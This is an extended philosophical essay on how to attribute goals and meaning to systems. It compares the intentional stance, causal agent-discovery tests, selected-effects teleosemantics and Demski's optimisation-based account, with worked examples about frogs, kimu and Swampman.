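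MEG can't separate a final goal from the steps towards it either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a target only through some intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. A system trying to affect next week's state must therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's. This lets an observer look for goal-directedness without waiting a week, but the highest score needn't identify the final goal. MEG also evaluates every policy in the real environment, so the pizza drone with the faulty map would score badly for the goal of delivering pizzas.

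*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests avoiding a list of candidate goals, because a machine that makes paperclips isn't unintelligent just because it makes no staples. The post instead proposes measuring how well a system tends to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring energy. An observer could then compare equally effective systems and look for differences that resemble goals. A system that runs in circles would score low, however well the empty goal describes it. But the list of useful things itself comes from a theory about what agents with utility functions would do, and the method would underrate effective systems with unusual aims, such as the post's example of dying as soon as possible.

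### Behaviour when actions have different effects

A description that predicts behaviour well under familiar conditions may predict poorly elsewhere. Shah makes this objection to using the intentional stance in arguments about dangerous AI, because those arguments concern situations that nobody has observed. Even if the stance has predicted an AI system's behaviour so far, he sees nothing in the stance itself that justifies expecting it to keep doing so. jbkjr replies that one can require the description to work in new situations too, but agrees that this needs further assumptions about how the system works inside.

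MEG has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the environment.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent.

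In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should switch to left. The test is whether

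P(R | do(M = m)) ≠ P(R | do(M = m′))

for some pair of settings m and m′. R is the mouse's rule for choosing, M is a *mechanism*, meaning the way some part of the world works, and "do" means that the experimenter sets M while holding the other mechanisms fixed.

A second test identifies what the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting its behaviour to how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues combine these tests into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

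The empty goal fails here because a device that does the same thing whatever its actions lead to never responds to a change in a mechanism. The algorithm therefore doesn't label its output as a decision, and no prior or description language is necessary. But Kenton and colleagues' proof that the algorithm gives correct labels relies on strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every intervention, which excludes most animals, and must always break ties in the same way. They also assume that only decisions respond to changes in the particular way that the algorithm looks for. This rules out false positives by assumption, but a sceptic would want to know whether some natural process could produce one.

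The modeller also has to decide which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues apply the algorithm to a common machine learning design in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates how much reward each would bring. The actor is trained only to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to make accurate estimates. When the model includes both, the algorithm finds two agents. If the model leaves out the critic and its estimates, the algorithm finds one agent that pursues the reward. Both models are accurate, but the second is less detailed.

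MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm requires the mechanism variables to be specified, but the definition doesn't determine which variables those are. The same mouse can appear in two essentially identical causal models, one in which a mechanism variable controls the cheese's position and one in which the position is an ordinary variable. The algorithm finds an agent only in the first model, whereas MEG is the same in both.

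Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau and colleagues' method for considering only what a system does, which they say might lead it to classify a rock as an agent. This seems too harsh, because "stays where it is" is a short device description and would compete well with any goal-based description. Their argument that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress is more convincing. If a system makes a single choice between two options, one bit is enough to describe its behaviour, and no goal can shorten that description. Such a system may still adapt when the effects of its choice change.

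If the mouse learns about the ice from its own falls, a theorist could find this adaptation in its transducer. If the mouse can't learn but chooses differently under different conditions, something has replaced its transducer, and what matters is how the mouse came to have its policy.

Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. On this view, AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues cite as a strong candidate for the intentional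 stance, would be an agent only in combination with its training.

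## Goals fixed by a history of selection

An observer can ask why a system has one policy and not another, even if the finished policy doesn't respond to changes in what its actions lead to. Philosophers of biology have long asked the same question about organs. Many accept a *selected-effects* theory, on which the function of a trait is the effect that led natural selection, or a similar process, to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys teleosemantics, which uses such functions to define what a belief is about and what a desire aims at. On this approach, a system's goal usually depends on its past.

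The idea is more than a century old. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, traces it to three papers by the French philosopher Edmond Goblot, who counted both evolution and intelligent design as forms of selection.

### What a trait is for

In a later defence of the theory, Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Biologists who call this the function of the stripes usually mean to explain why zebras have them. But stripes can't deter flies until they exist, so the explanation seems to put the effect before its cause. The selected-effects theory avoids this problem by referring to earlier generations. Stripes deterred flies then, so striped zebras had more offspring than stripeless ones, which is partly why there are striped zebras today.

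The modern debate began with Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Godfrey-Smith remarks on how short this is. Philosophers in the 1960s had become used to definitions of function at least six lines long.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with the formula. First, it is unclear how anything could malfunction under the formula, since a stopped heart doesn't have pumping as a consequence. Second, the formula gives functions to things that have none. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, he is holding the pole because electricity is running through him, and it is running through him because he is holding the pole. The function of his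 grip would then be to let electricity run through him. Wright later added that the consequence must be beneficial in some way.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dropped the first condition and specified that selection must explain why the trait is there. On Neander's 1991 definition, the proper function of a part of an organism is to do what earlier parts of the same type did that

- contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives), and
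- caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping is a function of the heart.

This definition allows for malfunction. Garson explains that a trait's history determines which function it has, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped.

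Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption that a function explains why something is there. On the approach he started, a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole system. This doesn't require any history, but it makes malfunction harder to explain, because a stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation. Some defenders reply that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction, and others that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way. Garson accepts that biologists use both this notion of function and the historical one. In the sense that requires no history, a crushed kneecap simply permits different movements and isn't malfunctioning.

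Selected functions can also change. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flight isn't their function now, so several philosophers count only recent selection. This leaves open how to classify a trait before knowing its function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg suggest tracing the trait's line of descent, then dividing it wherever selection for some effect began or ended. The trait's function depends on which segment it belongs to.

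### Selection without reproduction

Garson extends the theory to anything that a population retains because of its effects, whether or not that thing reproduces, because some things have functions but no ancestors. For example, some connections in a brain last longer than others because of what they do, and an infant may keep using a piercing cry because it brings a parent.

This means one system can have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system might have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson thinks a theory of function should allow for this, just as a theory of belief should allow for people with inconsistent beliefs.

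A more serious difficulty is that waves erode soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones, so the hard ones remain because they are hard, yet nobody thinks a rock malfunctions if it wears away. Garson first replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting and each interact with many others. Critics pointed out that rocks in a tumbler meet both conditions. Garson concedes this and accepts that the theory needs revision. Requiring reproduction wouldn't remove the difficulty, because clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection.

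The purely behavioural criterion applied to everything, rocks included. History gives functions to far fewer things, but not yet to the right ones.

### How functions give states their content

A function sets a standard that a part can meet or fail to meet. A belief also has *content*. It represents the world as being a certain way, and it is false if the world isn't that way. A theory of content has to explain how such mistakes are possible. The simplest causal theory, which holds that a state represents whatever causes it, fails to do this. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Since small foxes can cause this state, the theory implies that the state means "cat or small fox", and that Joan has made no mistake.

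Fred Dretske's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, starts from *indicating*. A state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the state occurs only when the condition holds. The state represents the condition if its function is to indicate that condition. Since things don't always perform their functions, a state can represent a condition that doesn't hold.

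Dretske tested this idea with the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria along the Earth's magnetic field, down to the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In that case, the magnets misrepresent the world if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but are correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history of selection doesn't settle which function the magnets have, because the magnets helped the bacteria find low-oxygen sediment by indicating the direction of the field.

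Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that only a creature able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing can represent it determinately. Such a creature has no fixed list of nearer signals, such as magnetic fields, that its internal state could represent instead. This requirement seems to rule out innate perception. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, but he still held that only learning produces content that can explain behaviour.

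Millikan puts more weight on how a system uses its representations. She treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and holds that selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there really was danger, so the splash means that there is danger here and now. It can mean this even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough of them were correct for diving to be beneficial overall. A honey bee's dance is a more complicated message, whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its eyes and the muscles that respond to them.

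David Papineau begins with desires, so his theory bears most directly on goals. In his account, the content of a desire is the effect that led selection or learning to favour the ability to form that desire. The content of a belief is the condition under which actions based on it would satisfy the desires it combines with. If hunger and a belief lead a person to the fridge, the belief is roughly that there is food in the fridge, because the trip would then satisfy the hunger.

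This suggests how history could separate beliefs from goals. For the robot that opens the left box, ε couldn't show how much of the 0.7 chance of success reflected confidence about the apple's position and how much reflected a preference between fruits. If selection had already fixed the robot's goal as getting an apple, the rest would have to reflect its belief about where the apple was.

But many desires have no suitable history. The Encyclopedia's examples include a man's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree and a wish for sunny weather, which cannot affect the weather. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to simpler desires and beliefs, and that people recombine the concepts in them. Nobody seems to have worked out this reply in detail. Papineau's account of belief also needs to deal with the fact that a trip to the fridge depends on many beliefs at once,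 including one about where the fridge is.

Nicholas Shea (2018) proposes that a system has the *task function* of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome robustly and some process has stabilised this behaviour. *Robustly* means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. Task functions need not come from evolution, because an outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by individual learning, or by having helped this particular system to survive. Shea also allows a designer's intentions to take the place of stabilisation.

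To represent anything, the system must also have internal parts that stand in a usable relation to its surroundings, for instance by carrying information about them. A theorist could check much of the robustness condition by examining a transducer, but checking the stabilisation condition requires evidence about the past.

### The frog and the small dark thing

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly it can eat. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps at a windblown seed, it has made a mistake according to the first two answers but not the third.

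Jerry Fodor objected that a history of selection can't settle whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. If all flies in the frog's environment are small dark moving things, and all small dark moving things there are flies, then snapping at one is snapping at the other, and selection has favoured both equally. Neander pointed out that the problem remains even when some things have one property without the other. Selection favoured a whole chain of effects, in which the frog responds to something small and dark, catches it, digests it and lives to reproduce, and every step contributed.

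The main replies emphasise different parts of the chain:

| Proposal | What the state represents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | The tongue mechanism feeds the frog only if food is there |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | The visual system responds to these features and not to nutrition |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | All these properties contributed to selection |
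| Martínez | A fly | The natural kind explains why the properties occur together |

Critics argue that Millikan's reasoning makes the content too specific. An infected fly doesn't benefit the frog, nor does any fly when a crow is standing nearby, so the state would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of detecting such things, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about them. Neander similarly argues that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition, since no frog ever had one.

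Neander's answer leaves room for error, since a frog with certain kinds of brain damage tries to catch its own limbs, which aren't small dark things. Neander also argues that her answer fits how scientists explain vision, since they take the brain to represent surface features first. Others doubt that the question needs a definite answer. Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless. In a more recent paper, Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and argues that it probably doesn't extend to human beliefs.

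Millikan's and Neander's answers may be compatible, because Neander's theory covers only perception and leaves open what the frog's snapping is for. The frog might perceive a small dark thing and snap at it to get food.

### The two criteria in the same notation

Philosophers have mostly stated the selected-effects theory in words. The following version in terms of transducers comes neither from them nor from McGregor and colleagues:

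- *Intentional stance:* an observer may attribute ε to a system with policy π if π is optimal for ε.
- *Selected effects:* ε is the goal of a system with policy π if selection retained π because of its success in ε.

The first criterion allows the observer to invent ε, but the second requires ε to describe circumstances in which the policy was actually used and ⊤ to mark the effect that led to the policy being retained. Neither criterion requires the system to be able to detect ⊤.

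The second criterion doesn't require π to be optimal. Suppose three small dark things pass a frog each day. Each is a fly with probability 0.6 and otherwise a seed. The frog never misses when it snaps, and success means eating at least one fly.

| Policy | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Snap at everything | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 |
| Snap half the time | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 |
| Snap one time in five | 1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.319 |

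Suppose no frog ever snapped at everything, and frogs that snapped half the time replaced more sluggish ones because they ate more flies. Eating flies is then the goal of their snapping, although they pursue it rather badly. Under the first criterion, an observer can attribute this goal to them only by limiting the comparison to a suitable constrained class.

The half-time policy is the best of the policies that actually competed, which makes them an obvious class to compare it with. But being the best in that class differs from having been retained by selection because of the flies. The policy might have spread by luck, or because the same gene also gave the frogs stronger legs. To establish the cause, one has to ask whether it would have spread if flies had been useless as food. Kenton and colleagues test for agents in a similar way, by changing what actions lead to, but here the change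 is to the past.

A damaged frog that never snaps shows that the second criterion, as stated, is too narrow. The frog's success probability is 0, and selection never retained the policy it has now. To say that it still has the goal of eating flies, one has to replace π with the policy of its ancestors:

ε is the goal of a system if selection retained its ancestors' policy because of that policy's success in ε.

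The system's own present behaviour no longer appears in the criterion. That is why a stopped heart keeps its function.

The historical criterion also excludes the empty attributions, without the complexity penalty that Orseau and colleagues and Kosoy needed. No policy succeeds in the doom environment, so selection can't have retained anything because it succeeded there. A testing environment would count only if ancestors had actually lost all further chance of success whenever they departed from the policy.

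The transducer notation doesn't remove the frog problem. One environment could signal success when the frog eats a fly, and another when it catches anything small, dark and moving. If, as Fodor assumes, these events always occur together, both environments give the same sensor values and the same ⊤ with the same probabilities, whatever the frog does. They are therefore the same transducer, so the notation can't express whether the goal is to eat flies or to catch small, dark, moving things.

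When four in ten of the small dark things are seeds, the environments differ, but the policies have the same ranking in both. In the second environment, snapping half the time succeeds with probability 0.875 and snapping one time in five with probability 0.488. The ranking therefore doesn't show which kind of success mattered. The causal question does distinguish them, because in a pond with seeds but no flies, frogs that snapped more often would have gained nothing. This supports eating flies over catching small dark things as the goal, but it doesn't separate eating flies from absorbing nutrients or having offspring, which are later effects in the same causal chain.

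### Same behaviour, different histories

Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, as an objection to Millikan. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise or red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

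Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu that saw a red flag among a crowd of snorf would eagerly join them. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

Suppose there is a second population of kimu, not in Pietroski's story, on an island without snorf, where the same mutation spread because the hilltops have fruit. Suppose also that a kimu from the first population and one from the second have exactly the same policy π. Both are then optimal for exactly the same ε, so an observer taking the intentional stance may attribute exactly the same goals to both. On the selected-effects criterion, however, the first kimu's hill-climbing has the goal of avoiding snorf, and the second's has the goal of finding fruit.

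So no function of behaviour alone can express the selected-effects criterion. Suppose a function F took any system's policy and returned its selected goal. F(π) would have to be both "avoid snorf", because of the first kimu, and "find fruit", because of the second. A function has only one value for each input, so F can't exist. An adequate function would also need the system's history as an input.

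More detailed experiments on the two kimu wouldn't help, because π covers the result of every such experiment and, as McGregor and colleagues note, leaves out the past. Examining the animals' insides wouldn't help either if they are physical duplicates. Most supporters of teleosemantics accept that physical duplicates can have states with different contents. The extreme case is a duplicate with no history of selection, such as Swampman in the philosophical thought experiment.

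The difference between the populations could still have observable effects over many generations. If the fruit trees died, selection would stop favouring the mutation on the island but continue to favour it where there are snorf. A biologist could use this difference to predict the future of each population, but not what either kimu will do tomorrow.

Some people take this as a reason to reject the historical criterion. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana objects that evolution explains how a thing with a function came to exist, but not what about the thing gives it that function. On Ramana's view, two hearts that pump in the same way have the same function, whatever their origins.

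Garson would reply that functions, like being a sibling or an igneous rock, depend on a thing's past and can't be determined from its present condition. Cummins's notion of function is closer to what Ramana wants, because it depends on what a part now does for the whole. The two kimu then no longer differ in function merely because of their pasts, but it is harder to explain why a stopped heart is still supposed to pump.

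## Goals fixed by optimisation rather than evolution

Processes other than natural selection also shape things according to what they do. A cartographer redraws a map until it matches the coast, and a training program adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski extended teleosemantics to all such processes. In his version, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he accepts that we can trace every purpose we see around us back to evolution. For example, evolution shaped people, who shaped gradient descent, which shaped language models. But he sees no need to make evolution part of the definition.

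### Why a map is about its territory

Mutual information is symmetric, so a map of an island carries exactly as much information about the coast as the coast carries about the map. Mutual information therefore cannot explain why the map is about the coast and not the other way round. Demski's explanation is that the map-maker selects the map to fit the coast and does not change the coast to fit the map.

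One alternative is to interpret a map in whatever way makes it fit the world best. Demski objects that some things fit by accident, and that false beliefs fit badly. For example, a blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London may have a detailed mental map of their surroundings that is wrong throughout. A defender of best fit could reply that the person's years of more accurate beliefs determine what the mistaken ones are about. Demski doubts that this will always work, and would prefer that the meaning of one symbol not depend on how well all the others fit.

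Asking which side changes when the two differ also separates beliefs from goals, which a teleo-environment couldn't do. A thermostat, for example, has a temperature reading and a setting (this example isn't Demski's). When everything is working, the reading, the setting and the room temperature all agree, so correlations can't distinguish them. But if the reading differs from the room temperature, the sensor changes the reading, whereas if the setting differs, the heater changes the room temperature. The reading is therefore like a belief and the setting like a goal. Philosophers call this difference the *direction of fit*.

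Lies are a problem for the theory. Someone who says "the sun is green today" to deceive a listener hasn't chosen the words to match a green sun, yet the sentence clearly still means that the sun is green. Demski answers that a whole community of speakers works to keep words accurate, by discouraging lies and correcting misuse, and this gives the sentence its meaning. If he calls a hose a "wire", he is optimising the word to correspond to hoses, while the more powerful community works against him. Meaning is therefore always relative to some optimisation process, and one word can have two meanings at once.

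### Judging a process by its results

All this depends on what an optimisation process is. Demski addresses that question in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), starting with Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns.

Yudkowsky turned this into a measure. He ranks the possible outcomes, chooses a baseline such as turning at random, and calculates how often the baseline does at least as well as the friend did. If one random route in 1,000 gets to the airport as quickly, the friend has about 10 bits of optimisation power, since 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. Demski thinks the baseline is artificial, because you actually believe that the friend will get you there whichever way the car turns at the next junction. To obtain the baseline, you have to forget that the friend is competent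 while keeping everything else you know, which requires already having identified the friend as an agent.

His replacement, *endorsement*, needs only the observer's honest beliefs. Alice, with probabilities P₁, endorses Bob's belief about X, with probabilities P₂, if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

Alice endorses Bob's "belief" about X if, on learning his probability for X, she would adopt it as her own. For example, suppose Bob glimpses a tossed coin in poor light and Alice thinks he sees it correctly nine times in ten. If he gives the side he thinks he saw a probability of 0.9, she endorses his belief. If he gives it 0.99, she doesn't, because she would still settle on 0.9. The word "belief" is in quotation marks because Bob's belief is initially just another fact in Alice's world, and reading it as a probability for X is her interpretation.

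For actions, Alice asks what she would do if she had Bob's goal and knew his choice. Let U(ω, b) be the value, by Bob's supposed goal, of action b in world ω. In its simplest form, Alice sees Bob as an agent with that goal if, for every action a he might take,

the b that maximises E₁[U(ω, b) | Bob chooses a] is a itself.

Demski calls this *control endorsement* and offers it as his formal version of the intentional stance. His general definition replaces the maximum with whatever method Alice uses to choose, so she doesn't need unlimited computing power. Meaning is the special case in which the goal is accuracy.

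The robot with two boxes shows how this works, again with numbers that aren't Demski's. Alice thinks that the apple is on the left with probability 0.7. She also thinks the robot has looked and that its sensor is right 80% of the time. If the robot goes right, her probability that the apple is there rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

so she would go right too. She would also follow it to the left, and therefore endorses it as looking for the apple. With a sensor that is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.39. She would stay on the left, so she doesn't endorse the robot. But an observer who started with even odds would.

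### Problems with endorsement

In the comments on *Meaning and Agency*, one reader pointed out that Alice won't endorse Bob's chess moves if she plays better than he does. Another thought that children are obviously agents, although adults do nearly everything better. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their goals. For the remaining cases, he would judge from the viewpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. A third reader suggested describing the actions differently, since an adult who had to pick up a toy by choosing the force in each muscle would do worse than the child. These replies are reasonable, but they make whether something counts as an agent depend on the choice of observer or actions, much as the earlier measures depended on priors and variables.

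The observer's own beliefs also determine what counts as a mistake, so unlike McGregor and colleagues' theorist, Alice can't attribute false beliefs. If she knows the pizza drone's map is wrong, she wouldn't copy its route, so she doesn't see the drone as trying to deliver pizzas.

Endorsement is also too permissive in some cases. Suppose a robot is stuck and always goes left. Alice learns nothing from its choice and would go left anyway, so she endorses it as looking for the apple.

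A worse case is the empty goal, where U(ω, b) is 1 if b is the action Bob takes in ω and 0 otherwise. If Alice learned that Bob does a, she would do a, whatever Bob is, so a tossed coin counts as pursuing this goal perfectly. Demski suggests that simpler utility functions make better interpretations, which doesn't exclude this one. It is very simple because it can refer to "whatever Bob does" as a fact about the world instead of listing his behaviour. Excluding it would require a rule about what U may refer to, like MacDermott and colleagues' rule that a goal must concern something other than the system's own actions. Demski says that defining U over both a world and a separate action feels odd and may need changing.

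He also wanted to measure degrees of agency. If Alice would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but wouldn't still follow Bob after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. Demski expected this ranking to be transitive, but a reader found a counterexample with three experts who each choose 0 or 1 to match a hidden coin. Y is wrong a quarter of the time and Z once in a hundred. X ignores the coin and plays 1 exactly when Z is wrong. Alice follows Y over X and Z over Y, but she doesn't always follow Z over X, because when X plays 1 she knows she should do the opposite of Z. Another reader recommended replacing endorsement with a condition called *Total Trust*. Alice totally trusts Bob if she would let him make all her decisions if she were certain that he shared her basic preferences.

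One commenter had a more basic objection, that people can predict a result without predicting its steps even if no agent produces it. Anyone can predict that a mountain will wear down without knowing much about the chemistry of rocks. The commenter regarded erosion as optimisation without beliefs or intentions, and so wanted to distinguish "optimisation" from "agency".

### What makes something look optimised

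In a dialogue with colleagues, Ramana Kumar describes an optimisation process as something that produces or selects things according to a criterion. These things need not have goals or optimise anything themselves.

Steve, the philosopher in the conversation, imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that together form a nearly solid sphere, and asks whether the pieces are supposed to fit together. John, the third speaker, says that the pile has this purpose, although the scattered pieces didn't. He would say the same if the pile had washed ashore by chance, because someone trying to make the pieces fit is a far better model of the pile than random drifting. This advantage shrinks and eventually disappears as the pieces lie further apart.

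John makes this more precise in terms of program length. Data are well modelled as optimised for an objective if the shortest program that generates them has the form "find the x that maximises this objective, subject to these constraints", and is much shorter than any program of another form.

If a van visits 100 addresses, listing them in order takes about 525 bits, because there are 100! ≈ 2⁵²⁵ possible orders. If the van takes the shortest route and the observer already has a map, describing it as "the shortest route" might take 50 bits. The empty goal "maximise similarity to this list" saves no bits, because it contains the list. Control endorsement did not penalise goals for their length in this way.

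Steve objects that a rock is compressible too, and that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe would compress everything. Physics can itself be written as an optimisation problem, using the principle of least action. John answers that an objective should be judged by how much further it compresses the data, given what the observer already knows. An observer without the map would have to describe the map first, and might save nothing by mentioning the shortest route. Kumar likes this because the measure is objective once an arbitrary starting point is chosen. Steve adds that different objectives may compress the same thing to different standards, in which case there is no single deep fact about its purpose.

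Compression by itself doesn't supply a norm. Steve recalls a lecture in which the philosopher Peter Railton contrasted real norms with a computer solitaire game that moves an illegally placed card back. A player who can't break the rules isn't really subject to a norm. John's approach can allow for failure, since he suggests looking for things that are *among* the best by some objective rather than the very best. A stopped heart still has valves and chambers that are easiest to describe as parts of a pump, but a heart crushed beyond recognition does not, although on the selected-effects theory its function would still be pumping.

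But Steve thinks that looking like the product of optimisation for pumping may not be the same as being *supposed* to pump. Kumar tentatively answers that things which work for something we care about are supposed to keep working. If so, we identify the function from the compression, and the norm comes from somebody's interests. This seems plausible for a hammer, but less so for the heart of an animal nobody cares about, unless the animal's own interests count.

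### Swampman

A copy with no history is the hardest case for a historical criterion. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and moves into his house, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes, because he never learned words by dealing with the things they refer to.

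Others used the example to object to teleosemantics. Nothing selected Swampman's heart or brain, so on the standard theory his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, and he has no beliefs or desires. Ramana and colleagues tell the story with a copy of Kumar. They find it obvious that the copy is thinking about the swamp when he says it smells terrible. They find it a little less obvious that he is thinking about coffee when he asks for a coffee shop, since he has never come across coffee.

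Many selected-effects theorists accept the consequence. Ruth Millikan did so as early as 1984, in the case of an accidental double of the reader. Steve considers this position unattractive, though common.

Demski reports David Papineau's reply that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, just as "water is H₂O" is a claim about actual water. We can imagine another chemical that behaves exactly like water, but this is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. Demski finds this reply acceptable for his purposes, because the case needs a thermodynamic miracle and doesn't matter for AI safety. The reply helps less if we want a general criterion of goal-directed behaviour, since the unknown robot that McGregor and colleagues imagine might also be unlike anything with a known history.

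Demski had first said that Swampman's thoughts do have meaning, because they "would still be well-understood as being optimized" to match the world, much as the wish to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. James Diacoumis objected in a comment that Swampman's thoughts haven't been through any optimisation. It may be useful to describe them *as if* they had, but then their history no longer makes them meaningful, and Demski has replaced teleosemantics with the intentional stance.

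Demski's response in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* is to distinguish two senses of "optimised":

- Something is *historically optimised* if an optimiser in its past shaped it.
- Something is *structurally optimised* if its present structure is well explained by the hypothesis of optimisation, whether or not there was an optimiser.

Swampman is optimised only in the second sense. Demski treats this as a choice between two usable theories. He grants that the structural theory is probably no longer teleosemantics as philosophers have understood it, but says it keeps the insight he cares about.

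### Messages in a cloud of gas

The structural sense also has trouble with messages that arise by chance. Atoms of gas pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe they will briefly spell "1+1=2". This matches the facts of arithmetic, so it seems to be a true statement that nobody made. One could reply that the hypothesis that gas carries meaningful messages predicts its behaviour very badly overall. Demski suspects that this reply fails, because we have to be able to judge things one at a time, and the hypothesis does very well for that patch of gas at that moment. In a footnote he says he isn't sure, and that perhaps we should consider an object in its context.

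A rough calculation, not in the post, shows how much depends on the footnote. If a patch of gas is divided into 1,000 cells, each equally likely to be full or empty, listing their states takes 1,000 bits. If "the message 1+1=2 in plain figures" takes 100 bits, it saves 900. But a pattern that compresses this well occurs at most about once in 2⁹⁰⁰ patches, so someone who searches the universe for one needs about 900 bits to record its location, which cancels the saving if the description must include the location.

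The same applies to Swampman. If he is standing in front of the observer, no extra information is needed to locate him, and "his eyes are for seeing" is an excellent explanation. If the observer has to find him among all the accidental heaps of matter in a vast universe, the information needed to locate him cancels the benefit of that explanation. An ordinary person doesn't have this problem, because evolution makes people common on Earth. Counting the information needed for location therefore brings back much of the historical criterion, but the gas counts as having meaning if that information is ignored.

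Diacoumis proposes a different way to attribute meaning to Swampman but not to the gas. He keeps the producer and consumer from Millikan's theory, such as a frog's visual system and its tongue, but drops the requirement that selection shaped them. Swampman has both, while the gas has no producer. If someone reads the message in the gas, the meaning belongs to the reader's mental states. His account also makes meaning a fact about the system, whereas he takes Demski to be content with a useful description.

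He concedes that his proposal may not determine *which* consumer a state is for. A history of selection identifies one, because a particular use of the state helped the ancestors. Without that history, any mechanism that responds to the state is a candidate. For example, the frog's visual signal might affect its heartbeat as well as its tongue, and the present arrangement alone doesn't make the tongue the intended user. Under Demski's structural sense, we can at least compare the candidates by how well they explain the frog, although two may do equally well.

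### Whether a past optimiser is enough

Demski also considers whether the historical sense could give Swampman thoughts, and suggests, half seriously, that the optimiser is the person who devised the thought experiment. A commenter argued at more length that if we drew Swampmen at random from all the accidental bodies that can speak English, most would talk nonsense about their supposed memories, so whoever stipulates a coherent one has selected it. This explains why the example is so strange, but it seems a poor basis for Swampman's beliefs, because they would then depend on someone who doesn't exist in his world.

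A better suggestion is that Swampman's thoughts are meaningless at first, but his brain soon starts to correct them as he looks around. Before long, his belief that there is a tree on his left has a history of optimisation by his brain. The gas can't acquire such a history because its message falls apart at once. Theories that recognise only evolution don't allow this explanation, although Garson's version, which includes selection within a brain, perhaps could.

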